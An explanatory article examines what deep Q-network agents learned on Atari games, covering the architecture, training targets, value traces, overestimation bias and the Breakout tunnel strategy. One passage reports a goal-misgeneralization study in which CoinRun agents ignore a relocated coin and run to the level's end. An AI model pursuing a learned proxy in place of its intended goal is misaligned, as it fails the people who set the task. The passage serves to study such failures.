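# What Deep Q-Network Agents Learned on Atari Games: Strategies, Representations and the Evidence for Them

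## What does a deep Q-network compute, and what can be inspected in it?

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes the screen of a video game as input and predicts how much reward will follow each move open to the player. A program can play the game by repeatedly choosing the move with the highest prediction. The network learns by trial and error from a reward, here the change in the game's score, an approach called reinforcement learning. The AI company DeepMind introduced the method with games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a DQN on seven games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), and it outscored all earlier learning methods on six. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used a larger network on 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), and it reached more than 75% of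 a professional tester's score on 29 of them.

Scores like these don't show what the networks learned. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and the trained agent learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and send the ball through to the bricks behind. DeepMind and many later researchers looked for evidence inside the network by plotting its predictions, mapping its hidden states and drawing heatmaps of the pixels that mattered. How much each kind of evidence is worth depends on what the network computes, and a DQN computes less than its seemingly planned play might suggest.

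### From the screen to a move

Most of this research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play Atari games on an emulated console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) describes a console with a screen 210 pixels high, 128 colours, 18 possible joystick actions and 128 bytes of working memory. A DQN receives the screen image but not the contents of that memory, so it has to infer details such as the ball's position from pixels.

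The program first merges each frame with the previous one, keeping the higher value of each pixel, because some Atari objects appear only on even frames and others only on odd ones. It then reduces the result to 84×84 grey pixels and stacks it with the three previous pictures, because a single picture of Breakout does not show which way the ball is moving.

The games run at 60 frames a second, but the network chooses an action only on every fourth frame and the emulator repeats it in between, so the network makes 15 decisions a second. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), who rebuilt the system to reproduce its scores, point out in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* that the four stacked pictures are the last four the network received, not four consecutive frames. They span twelve frames, a fifth of a second.

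DQN has no memory beyond that fifth of a second. The network carries nothing over from one decision to the next, so an object that left the screen earlier cannot affect the choice. If a DQN follows a long strategy in Breakout, it must do so by responding suitably to each short clip in turn, and the half-broken wall on the screen is its only record of progress.

Three convolutional layers process the stack. A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image and records how strongly each filter's pattern occurs at each position. The 2015 network has 32 filters of 8×8 pixels in the first layer, 64 of 4×4 in the second and 64 of 3×3 in the third. The filters move in steps of four, two and one, and the grid of positions shrinks from 84×84 to 20×20, then 9×9, then 7×7. The output of the third layer is still a coarse map of the screen. The next layer has 512 units, each of which combines all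 the numbers in that map, so its units no longer correspond to positions on the screen. Most of the network's roughly 1.7 million weights are in this layer.

The output layer computes a Q-value for each valid action as a weighted sum of the 512 activations. The number of valid actions ranges from 4 to 18 depending on the game. DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for every game, using the same design. The 2013 paper's plots of predicted values come from an earlier, smaller network with two convolutional layers and 256 hidden units.

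### What training asks of the network

Write s for the stack of four pictures, a for the action, r for the reward that followed and s′ for the next stack. The network's prediction is Q(s, a; θ), where θ stands for its weights. For each recorded step of play, training computes a target:

y = r + γ · max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

This is the Bellman target: the reward just received, plus the predicted value of the best action available next, scaled down by a discount γ of 0.99. If the game ended on that step, y is simply r. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the squared gap between prediction and target,

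L(θ) = E[(y − Q(s, a; θ))²]

where E is an average over steps drawn at random from a store of the most recent million. The symbol θ⁻ stands for an older copy of the weights. Without it, raising one prediction would tend to raise the target as well, and the numbers could run away. The program refreshes the copy every 10,000 steps, according to *Averaged-DQN* (2016), a later variant that reused DeepMind's setup.

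The training target includes the network's own estimate of the rewards that will follow the next screen, so most of what a DQN learns about distant rewards comes through a chain of its own predictions. The loss never requires it to predict the next screen itself. Mnih and colleagues call the method model-free because it fits the sum of later rewards without explicitly estimating how the game works. Accurate Q-values could still depend on something like a grasp of the game's physics, but training does not directly require one.

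The agent also makes some moves at random, so that it keeps trying moves it currently rates as poor. All of its moves are random at the start of training, and one in ten are random after the first million frames. In DeepMind's tests, 5% of moves were random, or about one every 1.3 seconds of play. The Q-values don't account for these random moves, because the training target is always calculated as if the agent will make the highest-rated next move.

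With a discount of 0.99 per decision, a reward 100 decisions away (about 7 seconds) counts for about 37% of its value, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A reward 30 seconds away counts for about 1%. Evaluation uses the full, undiscounted score, so the discounted return is a stand-in for the real objective. According to *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019), people use the discount anyway because it simplifies learning by giving the agent a relatively short horizon, and often improves even the undiscounted score.

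Because scores differ greatly between games, DeepMind also used reward clipping during training, replacing every positive reward with +1 and every negative one with −1. A Q-value of 5 therefore means something like five scoring events very soon, or a larger number spread over the following seconds, rather than five points. Hessel and colleagues note that when all the rewards in a game exceed one, an agent trained with clipped rewards maximises how often it scores instead of how much.

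Reward clipping can change what the agent does. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) tested Double DQN, a close variant of DQN, with an adaptive rescaling method called Pop-Art in place of clipping. In the shooting game Time Pilot, the unclipped agent learned to go quickly for a mothership, which brings many points and opens the next level. So an odd preference in a DQN's play may come from the clipped reward and have little to do with what the network can detect.

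In games with several lives, training also treats the loss of a life as the end of the game. This sets all later reward to zero, which strongly trains a DQN to avoid losing lives. Roderick and colleagues found that Breakout scores rose much faster with this rule than without it, and that the rule helped throughout training in Seaquest, a submarine shooter.

More accurate Q-values do not always lead to better play. Roderick and colleagues give an example with two actions whose true values are 2 and 3. A network that predicts 0 and 1 is wrong about both values but still picks the right action. After more training it predicts 2 and 1, which halves the total squared error, but it picks the wrong action. The choice depends only on the order of the Q-values. When no action matters much for the next few seconds, the values are so close together that a tiny error can reverse their order.

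### Agents with a separate policy

Many later studies of Atari agents examined actor-critic agents instead of DQN. In these agents, the actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic gives a single estimate of future reward from the current state. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, the best-known early example on Atari, in which the two outputs share all earlier layers. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again. A2C, which updates its parallel copies in step, and PPO, which limits how far one update can shift the policy, use the same principle.

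A DQN predicts a state's value as its largest Q-value and chooses the action with that Q-value. An actor-critic agent such as A3C has separate outputs for value and policy, so a heatmap for the critic may highlight things that don't affect the actor's choice. Results about A3C are therefore at best suggestive about DQN.

### What an investigator can look at

An agent's behaviour is the easiest thing to inspect, through recordings, scores and counts of how often it does something. The predicted values are the next easiest, because the network computes them for every action in a single pass and anyone can plot them over the course of a game. The hidden activations, especially the 512 in the last hidden layer, are just as easy to measure, but an investigator has to relate them to something else, such as the position of the ball, to interpret them. Investigators can also estimate how input pixels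 affect the outputs, either from derivatives or by altering part of the picture and running the network again.

These kinds of evidence differ in what they explain. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a stretch of play or a single action. A heatmap is meant to explain a single action. Digging the tunnel in Breakout takes a long stretch of play, so heatmaps of single frames don't necessarily explain it, however many there are.

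It is hard to check an explanation of why a trained network acts as it does, even though the game is fully known, down to each of the 128 bytes of memory. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that such an explanation can be "plausible, confident, and wrong" with no way to tell. They rebuilt the console as a differentiable program so that explanation methods could be tested on a system whose mechanism is already known. Their view seems a little too bleak for Atari agents, because an explanation usually implies something about how the agent would play on a screen it has never seen, and an investigator who controls the emulator can often produce that screen and test the explanation.

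### Four meanings of "the agent learned X"

Much of the disagreement about these agents comes from one sentence doing the work of four:

1. The agent does X.
2. The network holds information about X.
3. The network's output depends on X.
4. The agent pursues X wherever X appears.

Recordings can show what an agent does, but the agent may have memorised a sequence of moves. The emulator is deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same result, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) warns that a good score there does not distinguish such an agent from a robust player. DeepMind's tests of DQN began with a random number of idle moves and made 5% of moves at random, so pure memorisation is unlikely to explain its results.

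It takes little for a network to hold information about something. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists use the word "representation". In the most permissive use, any internal state that statistically depends on a thing represents it. By that standard the raw picture represents the ball, and so does practically any network that has not discarded the picture, trained or untrained. A stricter use also requires a convenient format, such as one from which a simple linear model can read the ball's position. Baker and colleagues stress that even then the system may never use the information.

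A DQN's last hidden layer can encode information that does not affect its Q-values. In a game with four actions, the output layer takes four weighted sums of 512 activations, so the activations can vary in at least 508 independent directions without changing any Q-value. Decoding the ball's position from this layer therefore does not show that the position affects the agent's moves. To test that, a researcher has to change the ball on the screen, or the activations that encode it, and see whether the output changes. Even if the Q-values change, the chosen action may not, since all the Q-values can rise together.

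The difference between depending on X and pursuing X is clearest in an experiment outside Atari. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agents reached it reliably and appeared to have learned to seek it. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

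The critic assigned high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest values to positions just before the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, moving away from the positions the critic valued most. A DQN has no separate actor, so it could not fail in quite this way, but it could just as easily learn to value the wrong thing.

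Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Atari training has much less of that variety. Breakout starts every game with the same wall in the same place, so a DQN can earn full reward without distinguishing the bricks from their usual position.

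## What do the value traces in Seaquest, Pong and Breakout show?

A value trace plots a DQN's predictions moment by moment during a stretch of play. Mnih and colleagues included one for Seaquest in their 2013 paper and added one each for Pong and Breakout in their 2015 paper. Screenshots accompany the curves, so a reader can match each rise and fall to events in the game. The curves partly support the idea that the agent spots chances and takes them, but it takes a little arithmetic to see how much.

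If a network's predictions are consistent with its training target, the state value V (the largest Q-value) changes from one decision to the next, on average, according to

V(s′) = (V(s) − r) / 0.99

When there is no reward, the value rises by about 1% per decision as later rewards get closer. When a reward of 1 arrives, the value drops by up to 1 because that reward is no longer in the future. Any other sudden change means that the new picture shows something the network could not predict from earlier pictures, or that one of the predictions was wrong.

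### An enemy in Seaquest

The Seaquest trace covers 30 frames, which is half a second of play, or two seconds if the count includes only the frames the network received. The value jumps when an enemy appears at the left of the screen, peaks as the agent's torpedo is about to hit it, and falls back to roughly where it started once the enemy has gone.

The jump fits the arrival of a new target. The earlier prediction presumably allowed for enemies in general, since more keep coming, but it could not allow for this one appearing at this moment. The prediction falls at the end because it no longer includes the clipped reward of 1 that the agent has just collected, not because anything went wrong.

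Discounting explains little of the climb in between. A guaranteed hit 15 decisions, or one second, away is worth 0.86. If the value rose by much more than 0.14 during the last second before the hit, the rest would have to come from the hit becoming more likely as the torpedo closed in.

The agent that produced this sensible-looking curve played Seaquest poorly. It averaged 1,705 points, against 28,010 for a human expert, and Mnih and colleagues attributed the gap to the game's need for strategies that extend over long time scales. The trace is too short to show whether the agent had learned any such strategies.

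### One wrong move in Pong

The Pong trace is more informative because it plots the actions separately. The agent controls the paddle on the right. At the start the ball is moving towards that paddle and every action has a Q-value of about 0.7. If the agent is certain to win one point and no other reward lies ahead, then 0.99ᵏ = 0.7, which gives k ≈ 35.5, so the point is about 36 decisions or 2.4 seconds away. But a Q-value combines the delay before a reward with its probability, so 0.7 could equally mean an 85% chance of winning a point immediately and a 15% chance of losing one (0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7).

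A little later the value of "down" falls to −0.9 while the value of "up" stays high. A Q-value is calculated as if the agent will choose the highest-rated action at every later step, so the network is predicting that moving down for even a fifteenth of a second will lose the ball, however well the agent plays afterwards. The agent presses "up" and hits the ball, and the value keeps rising until the ball reaches the left edge, when the values of all the actions reflect the reward of 1 that the agent is about to receive.

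The −0.9 also shows that reading the 0.7 as a single point is a fair approximation. Pong continues after a lost ball, so the value of "down" includes whatever the agent would win later. Since the −0.9 includes a loss of 1, all the later points add at most about 0.1, which means the network gave them little weight.

This is the best evidence in the three traces that the network tells actions apart by their consequences. Such moments seem to be unusual. In Seaquest, *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports an average gap of roughly 0.04 between the best and second-best action, against an average state value of about 15, for an agent trained with Double DQN. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) measures such gaps relative to the average action-value, and by that measure the Seaquest gap is about 0.3%. Delaying every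 future reward by one decision would lower a value of 15 by 1%, or 0.15.

The choice of move in Seaquest usually depends on differences far too small to see on a plot of V. The agent could pick its moves almost at random even if the curve followed events on the screen faithfully, and it could play well even if the curve were badly wrong.

### The climb in Breakout

While the agent is clearing the lowest bricks in Breakout, the state value is about 17. It rises to about 21 when the ball is about to break through to the top of the wall, and passes 23 once the ball is through. Tunnelling earns a high reward because the ball then clears many bricks by itself.

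For a steady stream of ρ bricks per decision, the value is

V = ρ(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = ρ / (1 − 0.99) = 100ρ

A steady value of 17 therefore implies 0.17 bricks per decision, or one brick every 0.4 seconds, and a steady 23 implies one every 0.3 seconds. According to Mnih and colleagues, each peak in the curve corresponds to a brick. The same rule gives the size of the drop after each peak. At a value of 17, one brick lowers the value to (17 − 1)/0.99 ≈ 16.2, and five decisions without a reward bring it back to 17.

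A steady stream of bricks probably doesn't explain the value of 17, though. While the wall is closed, the ball has to return to the paddle after each brick, which probably takes longer than 0.4 seconds. If the agent cleared one brick a second, the stream would be worth only 6.7. The other 10 would have to come from something else, such as a burst of 20 bricks in quick succession about 70 decisions later (0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.5). In that case, a value of 17 at the bottom of the wall already includes the points expected from the breakthrough. But a network that overestimates future rewards could also produce a 17.

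The rise to 21 could also happen without a moment of insight, because discounting alone raises a consistent value from 17 to 21 over 21 decisions without a reward, or 1.4 seconds.

### What the curves leave open

A trace shows the value at each moment but not the reason for it. The caption in the 2015 paper attributes the rise in Breakout to "anticipation of breaking out". However, by the time the ball is about to break through, the wall has a deep gap, the ball is high up, and fewer bricks remain. The value might depend on any of these. Finding out would require changing them one at a time, which can't be done with a recording of ordinary play.

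Each published trace also covers only a single stretch of one game, with no count of how often the same pattern appears elsewhere. The Pong trace would be much stronger evidence if it came with a measure of how often the value of the wrong action drops sharply in the last second before a miss.

Mnih and colleagues presented the 2015 traces to illustrate that DQN can "accurately predict state and action values". The traces don't show whether the predictions were accurate, because they leave out the rewards that followed. This is easy to check once a game is over, by computing the return at each step backwards from the end with G = r + 0.99·G′, using clipped rewards, and plotting it on the same axes. Later researchers made this comparison with averages over many games, but not for the published traces.

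### Average predictions during training

Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind also used predicted values to track training progress. Before training, they collected a fixed set of game states by playing random moves. During training, they plotted the highest Q-value in each state, averaged over the set. Scores were noisy, because a small change in the weights can lead the agent into different parts of a game. The average Q-value rose much more smoothly in all seven games of the 2013 paper. The researchers took this and the absence of any divergence as a sign that training was stable.

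The 2015 paper plots similar curves for Space Invaders and Seaquest over 200 training epochs. Because of reward clipping, the average predicted value stays below about 11 in both games, even though scores run into the thousands.

A smooth rise in the average predicted value is weak evidence that the agent is improving, because the average also rises if overestimates raise the training targets, which then raise later predictions.

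### Why the predictions run high

The max operator causes this kind of inflation. It is the part of the training target that takes the highest Q-value in the next state, and it tends to select actions the network has overrated. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the network's estimate for each is 9 or 11 with equal probability, independently of the other. Each estimate averages 10, but the higher of the two is 11 three times out of four, so it averages 10.5.

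Overestimation grows with the number of actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) showed that if m actions have equal true values and independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. This is 0.33 for two actions, 0.6 for four and 0.89 for the full set of 18. Even if the errors are not random, when they sum to zero across these equal-valued actions and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), or 0.29 for four actions with C = 0.25.

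The excess then passes backwards from target to target. If the maximum added a small bias b in every state of an endless game, the total error e would settle where e = 0.99(e + b), which gives e = 99b. A bias of only 0.05 per decision would add about 5 to every value. This is an extreme case, because real games end and the bias varies between states, but it shows how small errors could matter to a Breakout value of 17.

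The remedy in Double DQN is to let one set of weights choose the next action and another set evaluate it:

y = r + γ · Q(s′, argmax<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′; θ); θ⁻)

DQN uses the older copy θ⁻ both to choose the next action and to estimate its value. In the example with two actions, if the chosen action's value came from a second, independent set of estimates, it would average 10 and the bias would disappear. Double DQN removes only part of the bias because the older copy is a past version of the current weights, so the two aren't independent.

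### Predictions against actual returns

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained both algorithms with the settings of the 2015 DQN, for 200 million frames per run, and plotted results from six random seeds for six games. At regular intervals they ran the agent for 125,000 decisions and averaged the highest Q-value at each decision. After training, they let the agents play and computed the actual discounted return from each visited state. If the predictions were unbiased, their curve would end at the level of these returns.

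DQN's value estimates consistently ended much higher than the true values of its final policies, while Double DQN's ended much closer. DQN overestimated in all 49 games, by very different amounts. In Pong the excess was slight and DQN still played optimally. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor the estimates grew so large that they were plotted on a logarithmic scale. The agent's scores fell as these estimates grew, so a rising average-Q curve is not reliable evidence of better play.

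The authors also compared scores over 100 games per title, each with five minutes of play and 5% random moves. They expressed each score as a percentage of the distance from random play to a professional tester. The median over the 49 games rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN, and the mean from 241% to 330%. Starting the games from positions taken from a human expert's play made the difference in the median larger, at 47.5% against 88.4%. The improvement was far from uniform, as the raw scores for some of the games show:

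| Game | Human tester | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asterix | 8,503 | 6,012 | 15,150 |
| Wizard of Wor | 4,757 | 3,393 | 5,204 |
| Seaquest | 20,182 | 5,286 | 7,995 |
| Pong | 9.3 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| Breakout | 31.8 | 401 | 375 |

The score in Breakout, the game with the best-known trace, was slightly lower with the correction. It rose with *Averaged-DQN*, which computes the target from the average of several past networks. Anschel, Baram and Shimkin ran seven trials per game and measured scores at the end of training. Averaging ten networks lowered the value estimates in Breakout and raised the score from 245 to 382, with much less variation between trials. In Seaquest the score rose from 3,775 to 9,962. Plain DQN finished Asterix with 196 points, below the 210 of random play. The much higher DQN score for Asterix in the table probably comes from a network saved before the collapse,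 since the usual practice is to keep the best network from each run.

It is unclear how much of the gap in the 2015 comparison comes from random moves. Q-values don't account for them, so if the agents moved at random the usual 5% of the time while their returns were measured, even perfect predictions would have looked somewhat too high. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, reduced random moves to one in a thousand and averaged the prediction minus the discounted, clipped return over every decision in all completed games. Double DQN still overestimated returns in 56 of 57 games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where their agents found no rewards.

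Their own method trains two sets of Q-values, each on targets evaluated by the other. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and scored better in 47. Using two separate networks lowered the estimates further, often to below the true returns, but scored worse than a single network with two outputs on shared layers. Accurate values and high scores are therefore related, but one does not guarantee the other.

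### How far off the values can be

Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, looked for impossibly high value estimates. With clipped rewards and a discount of 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, the discounted total of a reward of 1 at every decision forever. They ran 336 configurations of DQN-like agents three times each on 57 games, with smaller networks and only about 20 million frames per run. When the network being trained also supplied its own targets, 61% of runs produced values above 100. Some estimates passed a million and later fell back to plausible levels. Runs that used an older copy of the weights for the targets were much more stable.

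Values above 100 usually went with poor scores. In some runs with values around 1,000, the agent still played reasonably well, which the authors explain by saying that the ranking of the actions was roughly preserved.

This matters most for the Seaquest trace. Breakout's values of 17 to 23 are well inside the possible range, and Pong's are close to what its rewards allow. DeepMind introduced the older copy of the network in the 2015 version, so the 2013 agent belongs to the less stable family, although "Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" reported no divergence.

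The Breakout values could be inaccurate even though they are possible, and knowing the network's average bias wouldn't tell us its error at a single moment. If the network were 3 too high everywhere, the whole curve would move up by 3 and the climb to the breakthrough would stay the same size. But Anschel and colleagues argue that the bias is uneven, and larger where the actions have similar values or a long stretch of play lies ahead. In Breakout, the actions should have nearly equal values whenever the ball is far from the paddle, so part of the rise and fall in the trace could be the bias changing as the ball moves.

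## What was the Breakout tunnel strategy, and why did training favour it?

Breakout on the Atari 2600 starts with a wall of six rows of 18 bricks, with empty space between the wall and the ceiling. A ball that gets into that space bounces between the ceiling and the bricks and can knock out many of them before it comes back down. To get the ball there, the player has to clear a gap through the wall. A player who just keeps returning the ball will eventually open one by accident, but in the tunnel strategy the player opens one early by repeatedly aiming at the same part of the wall.

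Mnih and colleagues described the strategy in a single sentence of their 2015 paper. They wrote that DQN can discover "a relatively long-term strategy" in certain games, such as Breakout, where the agent learns "the optimal strategy" of first digging a tunnel around the side of the wall and then sending the ball behind it. A supplementary video shows how the agent's play developed over training. In the next sentence, they acknowledged that games that demand longer planning, such as Montezuma's Revenge, remained a major challenge for DQN and every other agent.

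The paper doesn't report how often the agent tunnelled or how many shots it needed. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), who introduce a rebuilt Breakout for testing agents in *TOYBOX*, describe the 2015 claim as something Mnih and colleagues "speculated". That's a little harsh, since the video shows a tunnel, though it can't show whether the agent was aiming for one.

### How the claim grew

The paper appeared in late February 2015, and that week's publicity already used stronger wording. On Google's research blog, *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) described "surprisingly far-sighted strategies" that let DQN reach "the maximum attainable score" in certain games, and again gave Breakout as the example. *Artificial intelligence program teaches itself to play Atari games* (Jacobson, 2015), for the American broadcaster PBS, added that the research team hadn't thought of tunnelling.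 Discover's *Google's Artificial Intelligence Masters Classic Atari Video Games* reported that the computer found and exploited "the optimal strategy" after 600 episodes.

In a lecture at Oxford a year later, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2016) said that the agent missed the ball most of the time after 100 games, was about as good as any human after 300, and was digging tunnels after another 200. He joked that his developers, who were not so good at Breakout, had learned the trick from their own system. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, a critique of the field, quotes a stronger claim from a widely shared video, that after 240 minutes of training the system "realizes" that tunnelling is the most effective technique.

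It is hard to tell from these accounts how much practice the agent needed. If the 240 minutes were minutes of play, they were less than half a percent of the 38 days of game experience in a full training run, but they could equally be elapsed real time. Foley and colleagues point out that the game is named after breaking out, so the strategy was not obscure. The new part was that nobody had programmed it or described it to the agent.

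### Was it the maximum score?

In the comparison that van Hasselt and colleagues published with Double DQN, DQN averaged 401 points in Breakout, less than half of the maximum of 864. The cartridge has two identical walls worth 432 points each, and *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) confirms that the game ends at 864. Kumaran and Hassabis may have meant a single wall, but the average was still 7% short of that.

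*Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016), an early study of what DQNs learn, instead gives a maximum of 896 points, from two screens of 448. Those figures are for the arcade machine, whose wall has eight rows, two each at 1, 3, 5 and 7 points, so a column is worth 32 points and 14 columns are worth 448. The cartridge has six rows, two each at 1, 4 and 7 points, so a column is worth 24 points and 18 columns are worth 432.

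Zahavy and colleagues also report that the best agents of the time scored about 450 points, which by the corrected figure is one cleared wall and a few bricks of the next. They suspect that these agents could not transfer their skill to the second screen. They saw their own DQN get stuck near the end of a wall, with the ball repeating a fixed path that missed the last few bricks.

Later agents scored much higher than the 2013 DQN. *Interpretable experiential learning* lists an average of 168 and a best game of 225 for the 2013 DQN, compared with 31 for a human expert. It lists 837 to 864 for R2D2, a descendant of DQN with a memory, and 864 for MuZero, which searches ahead using a learned model of the game.

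The way points are spread across the wall helps explain the human figure. The bottom two rows together are worth only 36 points, while the top two are worth 252, or 58% of the wall. Clearing the top three rows earns 324 points, compared with 108 for the same number of bricks in the bottom three. Much of DQN's lead over the human tester could therefore come from where it hit the wall, since tunnelling takes the ball straight to the highest-scoring bricks.

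### Why the points don't explain it

Because of reward clipping, every brick counted as +1 in training, whether it was worth one point or seven, so DQN could not learn that the top bricks were worth more. A human player might dig a tunnel to reach the seven-point bricks, but clipping removed that incentive for DQN.

When the ball is trapped above the wall, bricks fall faster and the ball returns to the paddle less often, so the agent has fewer chances to lose it. Zahavy and colleagues give both reasons and add that discounting makes the strategy even more attractive. Discounting may be the main reason training favoured it.

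Suppose that steady play earns 0.15 bricks per decision. Digging is slower at first, because the agent passes up easy bricks to aim at one column, so say it earns 0.10 for k decisions. Once the tunnel is open, the rate rises to 0.30. These rates are illustrative, not measured. With a discount of 0.99 and an endless supply of bricks, the two strategies are worth

V(steady) = 0.15 / 0.01 = 15

V(dig) = 10 · (1 − 0.99ᵏ) + 30 · 0.99ᵏ = 10 + 20 · 0.99ᵏ

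Digging is better when 0.99ᵏ is greater than 0.25, which means k < ln 0.25 / ln 0.99 ≈ 138. So the agent has to finish the tunnel within about 138 decisions, or 9 seconds.

A tunnel takes at least six bricks. At 0.10 bricks per decision, that is 60 decisions, and digging is then worth 20.9, compared with 15 without digging. If half of the agent's shots hit other bricks, the tunnel takes 120 decisions and digging is worth only 16.0, so an agent with poor aim has little reason to dig. This could be one reason why the agent in Hassabis's account learned to return the ball well before it learned to tunnel.

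The limit of 138 decisions depends only on the ratios between the three rates, so slowing them all equally makes digging take longer without changing the limit. At a third of these rates, digging through six bricks takes 180 decisions, which is over the limit, so steady play is better. But the agent probably breaks bricks much more slowly while the wall is closed than once it is open, because the ball has to travel down to the paddle and back for each brick. If the agent breaks one brick a second in steady play (0.067 per decision), two thirds of that while digging, and still 0.30 per decision behind the wall, the limit rises to about 243 decisions. Six bricks then take 135 decisions, so tunnelling is better.

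The real wall also has only 108 bricks. In the original example, steady play clears it in 720 decisions, while digging for 60 decisions and then scoring at the faster rate clears it in 400. Both collect 108 clipped rewards. Counting only this wall, the limit on digging time falls slightly, from 138 decisions to about 132. Without discounting, the two strategies would tie, so a player who never missed, had no time limit and cared only about the final score would gain nothing from a tunnel.

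"Optimal" is therefore ambiguous here. Tunnelling can be the best way to maximise the discounted return, which is what DQN trains on, or the best way to score in a limited time, since DeepMind stopped its test games at five minutes. Mnih and colleagues don't specify which they mean, and they don't compare tunnelling with other ways of playing.

### The risk of losing the ball

Training treated a lost ball as the end of the game, but this gave DQN less reason than a person would have to keep the ball above the wall, because Q-values make no allowance for the agent's own later mistakes. If the paddle can reach the ball in time, a perfectly accurate network treats the ball as safe, however often the agent actually misses. The risk of losing the ball lowers Q-values only where no move would save it, or where the network can't distinguish safe screens from dangerous ones.

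Suppose one in twenty returning balls is impossible to save. The ball comes back 0.15 times per decision with the wall closed, but only 0.03 times with the tunnel open. The value of steady play then falls from 15 to 8.6, while the value of play behind the wall falls from 30 to 26.1. This makes the tunnel three times as good as steady play, rather than twice as good.

The agent can also lose the ball while digging, and a ball lost before the breakthrough earns none of the tunnel's reward. If the ball returns as often during digging as during steady play, the limit for finishing the tunnel falls from 138 decisions to about 112. If it returns less often, 0.10 times per decision, the limit rises to about 154. The risk of losing the ball therefore makes an open tunnel more valuable, but whether it makes digging one more attractive depends on details that nobody has published for these agents.

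### How one-step learning can produce a tunnel

The agent does none of this arithmetic, and its training target extends only one decision ahead. An agent trained this way can still learn to work for a reward several seconds away, as long as it sometimes reaches that reward by accident.

Ordinary play in Breakout thins the wall, and eventually a ball slips through and hits a dozen bricks in quick succession. Screens with the ball above the wall are now soon followed by rewards, so their predicted values rise. Suppose they reach 23, about the level in DeepMind's published value trace. The screen just before the ball goes through the gap brings no reward, but its target is now 0.99 × 23 ≈ 22.8, and each earlier screen gets a slightly lower target. If the flight from the paddle to the gap takes 15 decisions, the screen where the ball leaves the paddle ends up with a value of about 19.8.

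The angle of the rebound depends on where the ball strikes the paddle, so the agent can move slightly left or right to send the ball towards the gap. These moves now have higher Q-values than the others, so the agent starts to prefer them. The same then happens for screens with one brick left in the column, because a good hit there opens a gap, and then for screens with two bricks left.

Three features of DQN help with this. The first is the max in the target, which lets the agent learn from a lucky shot even if it played badly straight afterwards. Mnih and colleagues call this off-policy learning, because the agent learns about the best available play while following a different, partly random policy. The second is the store of past steps, from which the program can draw the same breakthrough many times. The third is that the network doesn't learn each screen separately, so raising the value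 of one screen with a nearly finished tunnel tends to raise the value of similar screens.

Given enough time, a value can move back along the chain without that last kind of help. The targets come from the older copy of the weights, which is refreshed every 10,000 steps, so in the strictest case a value could move back only one decision per refresh. Moving it back 138 decisions would take 138 refreshes, and a full run of 50 million steps has about 5,000.

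However, the agent must first reach a reward by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge, random moves almost never do, so there is no high value to pass backwards. Mnih gave Jacobson much the same explanation, saying that DQN learns by pressing keys at random and then working out what led to high scores, which doesn't work in some games. Breakout rewards the agent for almost every brick on the way to the tunnel, so although the strategy is long-term compared with returning a ball, the agent is never far from its next reward.

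### Is it a plan?

If planning means considering possible future moves and comparing where they lead, DQN doesn't plan. It uses four screen images to calculate a value for each possible action, then picks the action with the highest value. In the same Oxford lecture, Hassabis described the Atari agents as "a kind of stimulus response system" without much long-term planning. He contrasted them with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which combines pattern recognition with planning.

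Digging is a plan in the looser sense of a course of action that gives up something now for more later, at least under the rates above, where the agent accepts 0.10 instead of 0.15 for a while. But the comparison between now and later happened gradually, over many training updates, and its result is a set of learned values.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) gives two interpretations of the tunnel strategy. One is that the agent must plan many steps ahead to create a favourable position. The other is that the only intelligence is in the design of the training, which rewards delayed gratification. In support of the second, the study reports that agents trained for 200 epochs failed to put a new ball into play after losing one, even though they had learned early on to press the "fire" button to do so. The study attributes this failure to how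 rarely well-trained agents lose the ball.

Errors in the learned values are one fairly simple way this can happen. Pressing "fire" one decision late lowers the value by only about 1%, so a small error can make waiting look better than pressing. The screen doesn't change while the agent waits, so it makes the same mistake at every decision, each time valuing waiting as if it would press next. In DeepMind's tests, 5% of moves were random, and "fire" is one of Breakout's four actions, so a random press would end the wait after about 80 decisions on average, or five seconds. An agent that searched even a few hundred decisions ahead would find that nothing happens if it keeps waiting.

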